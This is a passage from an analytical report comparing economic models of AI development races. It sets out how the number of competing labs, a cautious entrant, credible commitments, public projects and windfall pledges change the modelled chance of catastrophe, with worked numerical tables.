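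*V* would not be positive if labs learned nothing from safety research, because delay would then only prolong their exposure and no lab would have a safety reason to slow down. In the main calibration, *V* is positive and rises with the research share over the range Gan compares. A month is worth 5.0% to labs that spend 11% of their compute on research and 0.25% to labs that spend 0.06%. Labs that have already slowed down a lot have learned most of what they need by the time the danger peaks.

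### How rivals raise the hurdle

A lab accepts another month of delay only if *V* is high enough to make up for what it loses by waiting. Gan calls this minimum the hurdle and derives it from the lab's payoff:

exp(−*H*ind) × exp(−*rT*) × (Π*p* + *B*).

Here *H*ind is the average of all the labs' hazards, so the first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens. The second factor discounts the payoff at a monthly rate *r* over the *T* months the lab takes to finish. The last factor is what the lab has at stake, which is a business worth *B* and a prize worth Π that it wins with probability *p*.

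Suppose three labs in identical positions, each with a business worth 100, compete for a prize worth 300. Each wins with probability one third, so each has 200 at stake. One lab considers finishing a month later than planned.

Waiting a month reduces the lab's payoff by 0.25% through discounting, at Gan's rate of 3% a year. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning by *κp*(1 − *p*), where *κ* is Gan's decisiveness of 0.075 a month. With *p* at one third, that is about 1.7 percentage points. On a prize of 300, the expected loss is 5, or 2.5% of the 200 at stake. Together, the two effects reduce the lab's payoff by 2.75%.

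In return, the hazard from the lab's own development falls by *V*. That hazard is one of three in the industry's average, so the industry's hazard falls by only a third of *V*. For the delay to be worthwhile, a third of *V* must be at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%.

The same calculation for *N* labs uses *π* for the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, Π/(Π + *NB*), which is one half in the example. A month of delay costs each lab *r* in discounting and *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* in lost chances of the prize. Since the lab counts only one *N*th of *V*, both costs must be multiplied by *N*, and the lab waits only if

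*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule slowed all the labs, none of them would lose ground in the contest, and they would count the whole reduction in hazard. The hurdle would then be only *r*, or 0.25% a month. Gan divides the gap between this and the racing hurdle into the hazard externality, (*N* − 1)*r*, and the contest for the prize, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

An extra lab raises both. It leaves each lab with a smaller share of the hazard to count, and it is one more rival from which to take the prize. The prize's share of the total stakes, *π*, falls as more businesses join the industry, but (*N* − 1)*π* still rises. With the prize worth three times one lab's business, the hurdles in percent a month are:

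| Labs | Discounting | Hazard externality | Contest for the prize | Hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

The hazard externality matters more than the table suggests, because the multiplication by *N* also magnifies the contest. In Gan's three-lab race, labs spend half their compute on research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan removes one force at a time and shows that neither alone produces that much research. Without the contest, labs would spend 0.33% of their compute on research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. If the contest remained but each lab counted all the hazard from its own research, they would spend 3.1%, and the chance would be 33%.

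The 2013 model has a similar mechanism, since a lab in it suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. In Gan's model, every lab's development is dangerous whoever wins, but a lab in a large field contributes a smaller share of the total danger. In both models, a lab benefits less from its own caution as the field grows.

### Results by number of labs

A higher hurdle means that labs stop slowing down earlier, at a point where more delay would still remove a good deal of danger. Gan's calibration gives these results:

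| | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Large changes in a lab's research share cause only small changes in its timeline. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period by only about four months. This is because research has diminishing returns and each lab's compute doubles every six months regardless, so a slow lab has far more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

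With no rivals (*N* = 1), the formula's hurdle is *r*, the same as under a common rule, so a lone lab would run a 6% chance of catastrophe. A second lab adds 47 percentage points, a third adds 22, a fourth adds about 6 and a fifth adds nothing. Most of the increase comes from the first rival, and "every extra lab" overstates Gan's own results. Because 5% of compute is reserved for safety, each lab can spend at most 95% on research, and with four labs they all already do. A fifth lab raises the hurdle further, but the labs can't go any faster.

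That limit is not very reassuring, because it depends on how Gan calibrated the model. Gan set the decisiveness of the contest so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. If the real industry has five labs that spend half, fitting the model to five would raise the limit, and a sixth lab could still make them faster.

The 6% figure comes from Gan's common rule, which is best for labs that are patient and count only the value they will have at the end. These labs ignore what customers lose by waiting almost six years. When Gan limits the delay to twelve months, the best common rule gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe, which is only a little better than a race between two labs.

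In Gan's model, an extra lab raises the risk only by making all the labs go faster. Gan divides the hazard by the number of labs, so three labs are exactly as dangerous as two going at the same speed. This isolates the effect of competition, but it describes the physical danger oddly, because each existing system becomes less hazardous when another lab is founded. In a variant where each lab's hazard doesn't shrink as labs are added, labs can slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises from one lab to five in the cases Gan calculates.

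### How far to trust the numbers

The three-lab row is an input to the calibration. The three companies, the 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, as does the 40% chance of catastrophe under a regime where outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The calibration uses the 40% figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the risk, with the added assumption that the regime works like a twelve-month pause. The model itself produces the other rows, which show how labs would behave if their number or their incentives changed.

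Gan also assumes, rather than estimates, that racing labs spend half their compute on research, that the prize is half of what the industry has at stake, and that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale. Labs cover that half in about the last three months of a full-speed takeoff.

Decisiveness matters as much as the number of labs. If the contest were half as decisive, three labs would take 29.4 months and run a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than the chance with two labs in the main calibration. If it were twice as decisive, they would be at the 95% limit, with an 81% chance of catastrophe. Gan fits decisiveness to an assumed research share, not to evidence about how customers reward a lead. The labs' assumed spending determines only the product of *κ* and *π*, so it is consistent with either a small prize that depends heavily on timing or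 a large one that depends on it less.

The danger at full speed is just as uncertain. Gan also refits the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe, again so that three labs spend half their compute on research. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3% a month to 1.7%, and a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 4%. Racing still looks far worse than coordination, but the difference is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

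When the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, the calibration fails because no value of *κ* makes three labs settle on a 50% research share. A short takeoff packs the same total danger into fewer months, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and labs have more reason to hurry through. With a nine-month takeoff, a month of delay adds about 0.064 of hazard through exposure, compared with 0.026 in the main case, while the benefit from extra knowledge hardly changes. If *κ* stays at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of nine or twelve months race at the 95% limit. The assumption that they would stop at 50% therefore fails for these short takeoffs, but the result that competition makes them fast still holds.

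The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month of delay is worth only 0.63% to labs that spend half their compute on research. Discounting and the hazard externality put the hurdle for three labs at 0.75%, so they would choose a faster pace even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that allows for slower development. Anyone who thinks the full-speed risk is below about 11.8% can't use Gan's table to judge how much harm a new lab would do.

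The ranking by number of labs has firmer support than the percentages. Gan proves that the hurdle rises with every additional lab for any positive discount rate, decisiveness, prize and business, provided that these stay fixed and the labs divide the hazard equally. Labs therefore go faster, or at least no slower, as their number grows if the value of a month rises with speed. It does not always do so. With a nine-month takeoff, for example, the value peaks when labs spend 16% of their compute on research and falls if they spend more.

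### Whether a new lab divides resources or adds them

The two models make opposite assumptions about where a new lab gets its resources. In the fragmentation result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the industry's total resources are fixed, so a newcomer's share comes from the other firms. In Gan's model, a newcomer has as much compute as each existing lab, and the existing labs keep all of theirs, so going from two labs to three increases the industry's compute by half.

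A breakaway lab, founded by people who leave an existing one, partly divides the existing pool of resources and partly adds to it. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which lost their work. A new lab's funding divides the pool if its investors would otherwise have backed an existing lab, and adds to it if they would have put the money into something other than AI. When manufacturers can't meet demand for chips, a new lab takes chips that its rivals would otherwise get, but over several years its orders may lead manufacturers to produce more.

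The difference matters because a lab that loses staff and chips to a newcomer has less to race with. That may slow it down, even if it shifts its remaining resources from safety to speed. A newcomer that brings its own resources doesn't slow the existing labs, and in Gan's model they respond by going faster.

Combining the results of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also covers a newcomer with its own resources. Suppose three firms first share the resources that two used to have, which raises the conditional risk. Outside money then expands the three firms until each is as large as each of the original two was, so AGI comes even sooner. If the industry is above its critical size, the money raises the conditional risk further. Below that size, the money lowers the conditional risk and may offset some or all of the harm from splitting the original resources three ways. This assumes that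 the critical size does not change as firms get richer.

On this reasoning, a well-funded breakaway lab is most clearly harmful in an industry that is already crowded. In a small industry, the abstract result about fragmentation doesn't establish whether such a lab is harmful, because part of the harm it describes comes from spreading the same resources more thinly. In Gan's model, a newcomer's extra resources can't offset the harm, because safety knowledge depends on how long a lab has worked on safety and what share of its compute it devotes to that work. A newcomer with ten times as much compute would learn no faster.

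## The view that extra labs can matter little or even help

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) presents a model in which a race with three or more labs can be safer than a race with two. The labs have no pool of resources to divide and decide only how tightly to restrict what they build. Polborn later co-wrote the fragmentation model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which suggests that adding labs has the opposite effect. The 2025 model starts from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, whoever had built the bomb.

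### The loosest lab sets the danger

Each lab in Polborn's model chooses a level of looseness, *x*, which for AI is how much a system may do without human control. A higher *x* makes the technology stronger and has no direct downside, but beyond some threshold the technology causes a catastrophe. The threshold is unknown and is the same for every lab. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest choice any lab makes, which makes this a weakest-link risk.

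If no catastrophe happens, the labs compete for a prize in a ratio-form contest with decisiveness *α*. A lab's chance of winning is its *x*^*α* divided by the sum of *x*^*α* over all labs.

A catastrophe is worth −1 to every lab, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth *π*. So *π* measures the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe (Gan uses the same letter for something else). A lab with a *π* of 0.5 would accept a one-point increase in the percentage chance of catastrophe in return for a two-point increase in its chance of winning. An enmity of *e* corresponds to a *π* of *e*/(1 − *e*), so an enmity of 0.5 corresponds to a *π* of 1.

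Labs can have different values of *π*, but in equilibrium they all choose the same looseness. If one lab is stricter than its loosest rival, it can loosen a little and raise its chance of winning without adding to the danger, because that rival's choice already determines the danger. The stricter lab therefore keeps loosening until it matches that rival, after which loosening further would increase the danger.

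The common level depends only on the lab with the highest *π*. When all the labs are at the same level, going a step further would bring any of them the same extra chance of winning and the same extra danger, so the lab that values the prize most has the strongest reason to do it. If that lab would rather stay at the common level, so would all the others. Polborn calls this lab the most reckless player.

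More than one level of restrictions can be an equilibrium. Every lab dropping all restrictions is always one, because a lab that tightened its own would lose ground without making anyone safer. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, following Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in weakest-link games have a natural reason to coordinate on the best one. If the labs chose in turn, the safest equilibrium would be the only one. Real labs might fail to reach it, and if they ended up with no restrictions, another competitor would make no difference.

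### Why a third lab can lead to more restraint

Suppose all the labs are level and decisiveness is 1. A lab that loosens by 1% then raises its chance of winning by about (*N* − 1)/*N*² percentage points. The gain is 0.25 points with two labs, 0.22 with three and 0.16 with five, because a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field.

The lab must weigh this against what it would lose in a catastrophe. It would get −1 instead of an expected prize of *π*/*N*, so it has 1 + *π*/*N* at stake. Polborn writes that "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die," so the 1 stays the same as more labs join, and only *π*/*N* shrinks.

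In Polborn's model, a lab that goes further than the rest bears all of the added danger, whether or not it wins and however many rivals it has. In the 2013 model and the main version of Gan's, by contrast, a lab has less reason to worry about its own carelessness when it has more rivals.

Dividing the gain by the stake gives the incentive to loosen:

*k* = *α*(*N* − 1)*π*/(*N*(*N* + *π*)).

Here *π* belongs to the most reckless lab. A level of looseness can be an equilibrium only if *k* is at most what Polborn calls the survival elasticity. This is the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls when the loosest lab loosens by 1%.

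### Whether two is the worst number

Polborn's abstract states without qualification that additional players reduce recklessness. The formula supports this only for a small enough prize. With *N* as a continuous variable, *k* stops rising when *N*² − 2*N* − *π* = 0, so it peaks at

*N* = 1 + √(1 + *π*).

The peak is at 2.2 labs when *π* is 0.5 and at exactly 3 when *π* is 3. Since the number of labs must be whole, it is more useful to compare *N* labs with *N* + 1. An extra lab lowers the incentive to loosen when *π* is less than *N*² − *N* − 1. Going from two labs to three therefore helps only if *π* is below 1, and going from three to four helps only if it is below 5. This agrees with Polborn's Proposition 3, in which two is the worst number of labs provided *π* is at most 1. At exactly 1, two and three are equally bad.

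In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. The danger in the safest equilibrium is then *k*/(1 + *k*). With a decisiveness of 1, that gives:

| Labs | *π* = 0.5 | *π* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 17.2% |

A third lab cuts the gain from loosening by 11% in both columns. When *π* is 0.5, the stake falls by only 7%, from 1.25 to 1.17, so the labs become more careful. When *π* is 3, the stake falls by 20%, from 2.5 to 2, so they become less careful. With the larger prize, a race of five is exactly as dangerous as a race of two.

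These differences are small compared with the effect of the first rival. A lone lab would be certain to win, so it would choose complete safety. Adding a second lab raises the danger from zero to 9% or 23%, and the danger stays well above zero even with ten labs.

Polborn regards a *π* below 1 as a mild assumption. A lab with a *π* of 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between the prize and a catastrophe, and Polborn thinks almost anyone would refuse that bet. This seems right for a commercial prize, but *π* compares winning with seeing a rival win, and a government or a lab's founders may think a rival's victory would be terrible. The payoffs of 100, 20 and 0 in this report's first section correspond to a *π* of 4, which makes three the worst number of labs. As enmity approaches 1, *π* grows without limit and the incentive approaches *α*(*N* − 1)/*N*,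 which rises with every lab added. At that extreme, the effect of adding labs has the same direction in Polborn's model as in the 2013 one.

Decisiveness can matter far more than the number of labs. For any positive *π*, if decisiveness is high enough, the only equilibrium is for every lab to drop all restrictions. Below that threshold, the danger can still be large even when labs care little about winning. In Polborn's example, with a *π* of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 30, the formula gives a danger of 42% for two labs, 39% for three and 21% for ten.

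The formula overstates the fall in that example because it considers only very small steps. At the level it gives for ten labs, one lab could loosen by another 10% and raise its chance of winning from 10% to 66%, which would be well worth the added danger. Polborn's full equilibrium condition also rules out gains from larger steps. It puts the lowest sustainable danger at about 40% for three labs and 34% for ten, so extra labs still help in this example, but much less than the formula implies.

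### What an entrant's caution changes

In Polborn's model, a cautious entrant is a new lab with a lower *π* than the existing labs. It matches their looseness because holding back would reduce its chance of winning without reducing the danger. Its entry also leaves the highest *π* in the industry unchanged. The entrant can therefore affect the danger only by adding to the number of labs, not by being cautious.

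If two labs each have a *π* of 0.5 and decisiveness is 1, a newcomer with a *π* of 0.05 lowers the danger from 9.1% to 8.7%, and so does a newcomer with a *π* of 0.5. If the existing labs each have a *π* of 3, the same cautious newcomer raises the danger from 23.1% to 25.0%. The newcomer's values matter only if it is more eager to win than the others. For example, a lab with a *π* of 3 that joined two labs at 0.5 would raise the danger from 9.1% to 25.0%.

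An entrant that placed no value on winning would have no reason to match its rivals' looseness, but its restraint would not lower the danger. Polborn also considers a version where labs must invest to become looser. A lab that values the prize considerably less than the others may then invest less, but the loosest lab still determines the danger.

These conclusions depend heavily on the common threshold. In the model, the labs are developing variants of one technology, so three labs at a given level are no more dangerous than one. That is more plausible for a bomb that could ignite the atmosphere, where the physics is the same for everyone, than for AI labs whose systems could fail in different ways.

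If each lab's technology instead had its own threshold, independent of the others', each lab's choice would still satisfy the same condition, given identical labs and a decisiveness of 1. At a *π* of 0.5, each lab would run a danger of 9.1% with two labs and 8.7% with three. But the chance that at least one lab caused a catastrophe would rise from 17.4% with two labs to 23.9% with three and 29.6% with five. A cautious entrant would no longer have to match its rivals, because its own restraint would always remove some danger.

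### More careful labs in a more dangerous industry

The same split appears on a larger scale in Gan's variant where each lab's hazard at a given speed is fixed at a third of the three-lab total, however many labs there are.

If the prize is worth *b* times one lab's business, the part of the hurdle for another month of delay that comes from the contest is now

3*κ*(*N* − 1)*b*/(*N*(*N* + *b*)),

where *κ* is Gan's decisiveness. This is Polborn's formula with *b* in place of *π*. The resemblance comes from the stakes, because the business that a lab keeps if it survives plays the same part as Polborn's fixed loss of 1. Gan sets *b* at 3, so the peak is at 1 + √4, or three labs.

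The rest of the hurdle stays at 0.75% a month whatever the number of labs, so a fourth lab makes each of the others willing to slow down a little. The total risk nevertheless keeps rising. Solving Gan's equations gives approximately:

| Labs | Contest part of the hurdle, % a month | Compute spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33% | 4% |
| 2 | 6.8 | 34% | 55% |
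| 3 | 7.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 7.2 | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 6.8 | 34% | 87% |

Each lab is exactly as restrained when there are five labs as when there are two, but the chance of catastrophe rises from 55% to 87% because there are more sources of danger. Adding a fourth lab would leave the total hazard unchanged only if every lab cut its own hazard by a quarter. In the calibration, they cut it by about 5%.

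So even if competition makes each lab more careful, it may not make the industry safer. It does both in Polborn's model only because extra labs at the same level add no danger of their own. Gan doesn't prove that total danger must always rise, and with other parameter values the added restraint might outweigh the added danger.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

An extra competitor can also slow a race by giving a lab someone to learn from. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that must decide when to release an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can deploy in the first of two periods, or spend that period on beta testing and then decide whether to deploy. Testing may miss an unsafe system, but it never flags a safe one as unsafe. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm whose system proves unsafe pays for the harm and withdraws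 it.

If one firm deploys first and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market after the other enters. Choi and colleagues compare the firms' choices with what they would do if they coordinated their first-period decisions to maximise joint profit. They find that competition can lead firms to deploy too early or too late by that standard.

Deployment comes too early when testing is good and the first-mover advantage is large. Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it 100, and each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Testing is perfect, so waiting would reveal everything that deployment would. The first mover keeps 80% of the market, and the two systems are so similar that they are either both safe or both unsafe. The expected payoffs, with firm A's first, are:

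| | B waits | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 22.5, 22.5 | 9, 26 |
| **A deploys early** | 26, 9 | 17.5, 17.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms deploy early, and Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

The game becomes a trust game if the safety of one system is unrelated to the safety of the other. If B waits, A gets 34.9 by waiting and 31.0 by deploying early. If B deploys early, A gets 29.9 by deploying early and 28.8 by waiting. Being first is an advantage only when both systems are safe, because otherwise there is no later rival to hold off. Similar technology makes the race worse because it raises the chance that both are safe, from 20% with unrelated technology to 45% with identical technology.

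When testing is poor and the first-mover advantage is small, similar technology has the opposite effect. A firm can then learn more from its rival's release than from its own tests, so each would prefer the other to go first. In one example, the firms have identical systems with a 61% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 62% of unsafe systems, and the first mover keeps only 55% of the market. A firm with no competitor would deploy early, because its expected payoff would be 17 from deploying early and 15.8 from waiting.

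With two firms, a firm that deploys early while its rival waits and watches expects to lose about 0.5, and the rival expects to gain 17.6. If both wait, each expects to gain 0.7. So neither deploys early, although each would expect to gain 8.5 if both did. In this example, adding a competitor delays deployment.

A firm can benefit from waiting even when its technology is unrelated to its rival's and it learns nothing from the rival's experience. If the rival's system is likely to fail, a firm that waits may end up alone in the market. Choi and colleagues find that this motive for waiting is strongest when there is no first-mover advantage.

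They also examine how the problem changes with the chance that a system is unsafe, for firms that weigh the two periods equally and lose as much from an unsafe system as they gain from a safe one. As that chance rises from one half, the problem is first a race to the bottom and then too little early entry. Above about 73%, neither firm would deploy early even if they coordinated, so competition changes nothing. Below two thirds, a larger first-mover advantage can turn too little early entry into a race to the bottom.

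"Too little" entry here means less than would maximize the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that if an unsafe system would do great harm to everyone else, society is better off when neither firm deploys early, unless the second period counts for much more than the first. So firms that wait for the selfish reason of learning from each other may be doing what is best for society.

Other models provide some evidence that competition can favour safety in ordinary products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competing firms that build on one provider's AI model generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. However, the paper's formal model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

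The waiting result applies best to accidents that are serious but limited. In Choi and colleagues' model, when one firm's system fails, its rival is unharmed and can learn from the failure. If the failure destroyed both firms, as a catastrophe in Polborn's model would, neither would have a second period in which to benefit from having waited. Choi and colleagues also assume identical firms. They mention Anthropic as an example of how real companies differ over safety, but they do not model a firm that cares more about safety than its rival does.

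## The view that a cautious entrant can lower the risk

The models discussed so far give little weight to a new lab's caution, which the founders of safety-focused labs expect to make a difference. In the 2013 model and in Gan's, all labs are alike, and in Polborn's a cautious newcomer ends up as lax about safety as its rivals. The case for a cautious entrant is strongest if only the winner can cause a catastrophe, because the entrant might then win in place of a more dangerous lab.

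### The labs' own argument

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". The reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The document also calls commercial success central to Anthropic's mission, because it funds research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

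In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) puts more weight on changing what other labs do. Other labs could adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic published, and they would have to match any responsible practices that attracted good staff. Anthropic's published risk analyses would also help the public oversee the industry. Amodei calls this a race to the top, and says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

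Amodei's main example is recruitment. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates cite a practice to show they would fit in. This would give rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care, but the practice would still spread.

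A safety-focused lab can also press for laws that bind its rivals. Amodei says that Anthropic and other safety advocates have supported measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, but that these measures are not enough.

Amodei admits that a lab has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to "race to the top", which induces other labs to do both. If rivals copy Anthropic's precautions but also move faster to keep up, the danger they pose could rise or fall.

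### When entry lowers the risk

Suppose that only the winner is dangerous, and let *p* be the entrant's chance of winning. After entry, the total risk is *p* times the entrant's risk plus (1 − *p*) times the rivals' risk. Entry makes the race safer when

*p* × (rivals' risk after entry − entrant's risk) > the rise in rivals' risk caused by entry.

The left side is the risk the entrant removes by sometimes winning instead of a rival, and the right side is the risk it adds by making its rivals less careful.

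In a hypothetical example, entry raises the rivals' risk from 0.30 to 0.35, and the entrant's own risk is 0.15. The entrant then lowers the total risk only if *p* × 0.20 exceeds 0.05, which requires more than a 25% chance of winning. A 40% chance would lower the total risk from 0.30 to 0.27, while a 10% chance would raise it to 0.33.

The next table gives the chance of winning that an entrant would need if its rivals' risk was 30% before it arrived.

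| Rivals' risk after entry | Entrant's risk 5% | Entrant's risk 15% | Entrant's risk 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 7% | 12% | 29% |
| 35% | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| 40% | 29% | 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 44% | 57% | 80% |

An entrant with a risk of 30% would have to be certain of winning to leave the total unchanged. To lower the total, a new lab must therefore be safer than its rivals were before it arrived, not just safer than they are now. The number of labs also matters. If all labs are equally likely to win, a third lab has more than the 25% chance of winning needed in the example, but a fifth does not.

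The rule also applies to the race to the top. If the entrant's example lowered its rivals' risk from 30% to 28%, entry would make the race safer even if the entrant never won.

The rivals' risk is an average weighted by each lab's chance of winning, so it can change even if no lab changes its behaviour. Suppose two equally matched labs have risks of 20% and 40%, and an entrant with a risk of 25% takes a quarter of the wins. If it takes them all from the more dangerous lab, the total risk falls from 30% to 26%. If it takes them all from the safer lab, the total rises to 31%, even though the entrant's risk is below the original average. A breakaway lab could raise the total in this way if it drew its staff from the more careful of the existing labs.

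The result also depends on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. Suppose that without the entrant there was a 20% chance that nobody would finish the race, and entry removed that chance. The risk before entry would then be 24% instead of 30%, and the entrant in the worked example would need a 55% chance of winning instead of 25%.

### What caution costs the entrant

The rule treats the entrant's risk and its chance of winning as separate numbers, but in a race model extra caution makes a lab less likely to win. The no-information case of the 2013 model shows how much this can matter. With enmity and *μ* both at 1, two ordinary labs run a risk of 50%. Suppose a third lab joins whose capability comes from the same range but whose safety level is higher than theirs by a fixed margin. If the two ordinary labs then choose their best responses, the results are:

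| Entrant's extra safety | Entrant's chance of winning | Rivals' risk | Entrant's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 57% | 32% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 52% | 2% | 50% |

A cautious third lab does much less harm than an ordinary one, partly because it threatens its rivals less, so they cut their own safety less. But it lowers the total risk only if it is more than 0.5 safer than its rivals, and it then wins so rarely that the reduction is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

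This is a harsh test because the highest score always wins and the entrant has no advantage in skill. If luck counted for more, caution would reduce the entrant's chance of winning by less. A more capable entrant could also be more cautious and still compete, which helps to explain why safety-focused labs want to be at the frontier.

### Commitment and public entry

Two formal results from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to supporting the labs' argument, although their fragmentation result counts against it. In the first, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, if a company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. The race becomes safer, and every firm can end up better off.

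Such a commitment helps only in some races. In the trust game between labs A and B, a lab that commits to being careful leads its rival to be careful too, and its own payoff rises from 30 to 60. In the prisoner's dilemma between the same labs, the rival stays fast, so the committed lab's payoff drops from 48 to 16 and the danger remains at 20%.

When labs can choose any speed, a lab may slow down if its competitor does, because it then has less to gain from going faster. Suppose each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed. Against a competitor at a speed of 4, a lab that goes from 4 to 5 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 56%. If the competitor slows to 2, the same increase in speed raises it from 67% to 71%. The lab is also now more likely to win, so it has more reason to worry about the safety of its own system.

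For any of this to work, rivals must believe the commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. He describes this as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic took this step alone, but Amodei's other two steps depend on others: common limits on the pace of AI progress among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments worldwide.

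The other result is that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. According to the Harris School, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private labs to be more careful. The school says Switzerland is now advancing a similar approach.

A public project has two advantages over a private start-up. Taxpayers can fund it whether or not it wins, and a law can give it a mandate that its managers cannot easily change. The effect of each can be roughly measured by the hurdle in Gan's model, which is the smallest reduction in hazard for which a lab would accept another month of delay. In the three-lab race, a private lab's hurdle is 8.3% a month. Not caring about the prize would lower it to 0.75%, and a mandate that also made the lab count other labs' losses as its own would lower it to 0.25% or less,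 so most of the difference in this example comes from not needing the prize.

A public project might also make private labs more careful by promising to share the gains if it won, because the labs would then mind losing to it less than losing to a commercial rival. A government project that sought military advantage would not have this effect and might make its rivals more desperate.

A private lab can copy part of the mandate, but its own staff could set it aside more easily than they could a law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 so that it could sell shares to the public, identifies Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' profits. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*,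 concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

A frontier lab would find it much harder to copy funding that does not depend on winning. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $141 billion raised from investors. Philanthropy is unlikely to cover the difference, so a private lab at this scale has to earn the money from customers.

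### Pledging away the winnings

A private lab could still make the prize less important by adopting a windfall clause, a pledge to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues analysed this clause as a way to lower enmity.

Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner donates. Let *w* be how much a lab minds the money going to the chosen causes instead of to itself, on the same scale as enmity. A safe win is then worth 1 − *tw* to the winner, and a rival's safe win is worth (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *w*). Only the ratio of these values affects how much safety the labs choose, and it is the same as it would be in a race without a pledge and with an enmity of

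*e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tw*).

For example, if enmity is 0.5 and every lab pledges half the prize to causes with a *w* of 0.2, winning is worth 0.9 and losing is worth 0.65, or 72% as much. The effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. With two labs, public information and a *μ* of 2, the pledge lowers the risk of catastrophe from 23% to 13%. Each lab's expected payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.67, because it gains more from the extra safety than it loses by donating.

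A clause could also offset the harm from an extra lab. With the same settings and no pledge, a third lab raises the risk from 23% to 32%. If its founders persuaded all three labs to pledge half the prize, the risk would fall to 19%.

Labs have more reason to sign when more of them are racing. If they pledge the whole prize before they know their capabilities, they all become perfectly safe. With two labs, both gain from the pledge as long as *w* is below about 0.42. The limit rises to 0.54 with three labs and 0.67 with five. The last two limits are above the enmity of 0.5, so labs would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than gave it to the chosen causes.

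The labs may also sign a pledge after learning their capabilities. In the earlier example with a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chose a safety level of 0.6. At a *w* of 0.2, if both labs pledged about 45%, the leader could be fully safe without losing the race. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.91, and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.64.

Bova and his co-authors want the clause to take effect only once every competitor has signed, because otherwise a lab could benefit from the others' pledges without making one. This is a problem for a newcomer that cannot persuade its rivals to sign. But the payoffs imply that even a lone pledge would do some good. If only the leader made the 45% pledge, it could raise its safety level from 0.6 to 0.83, since the follower would have less reason to overtake it. The leader's level would also rise, to 0.67, if only the follower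 made the pledge, because the follower would gain less by winning.

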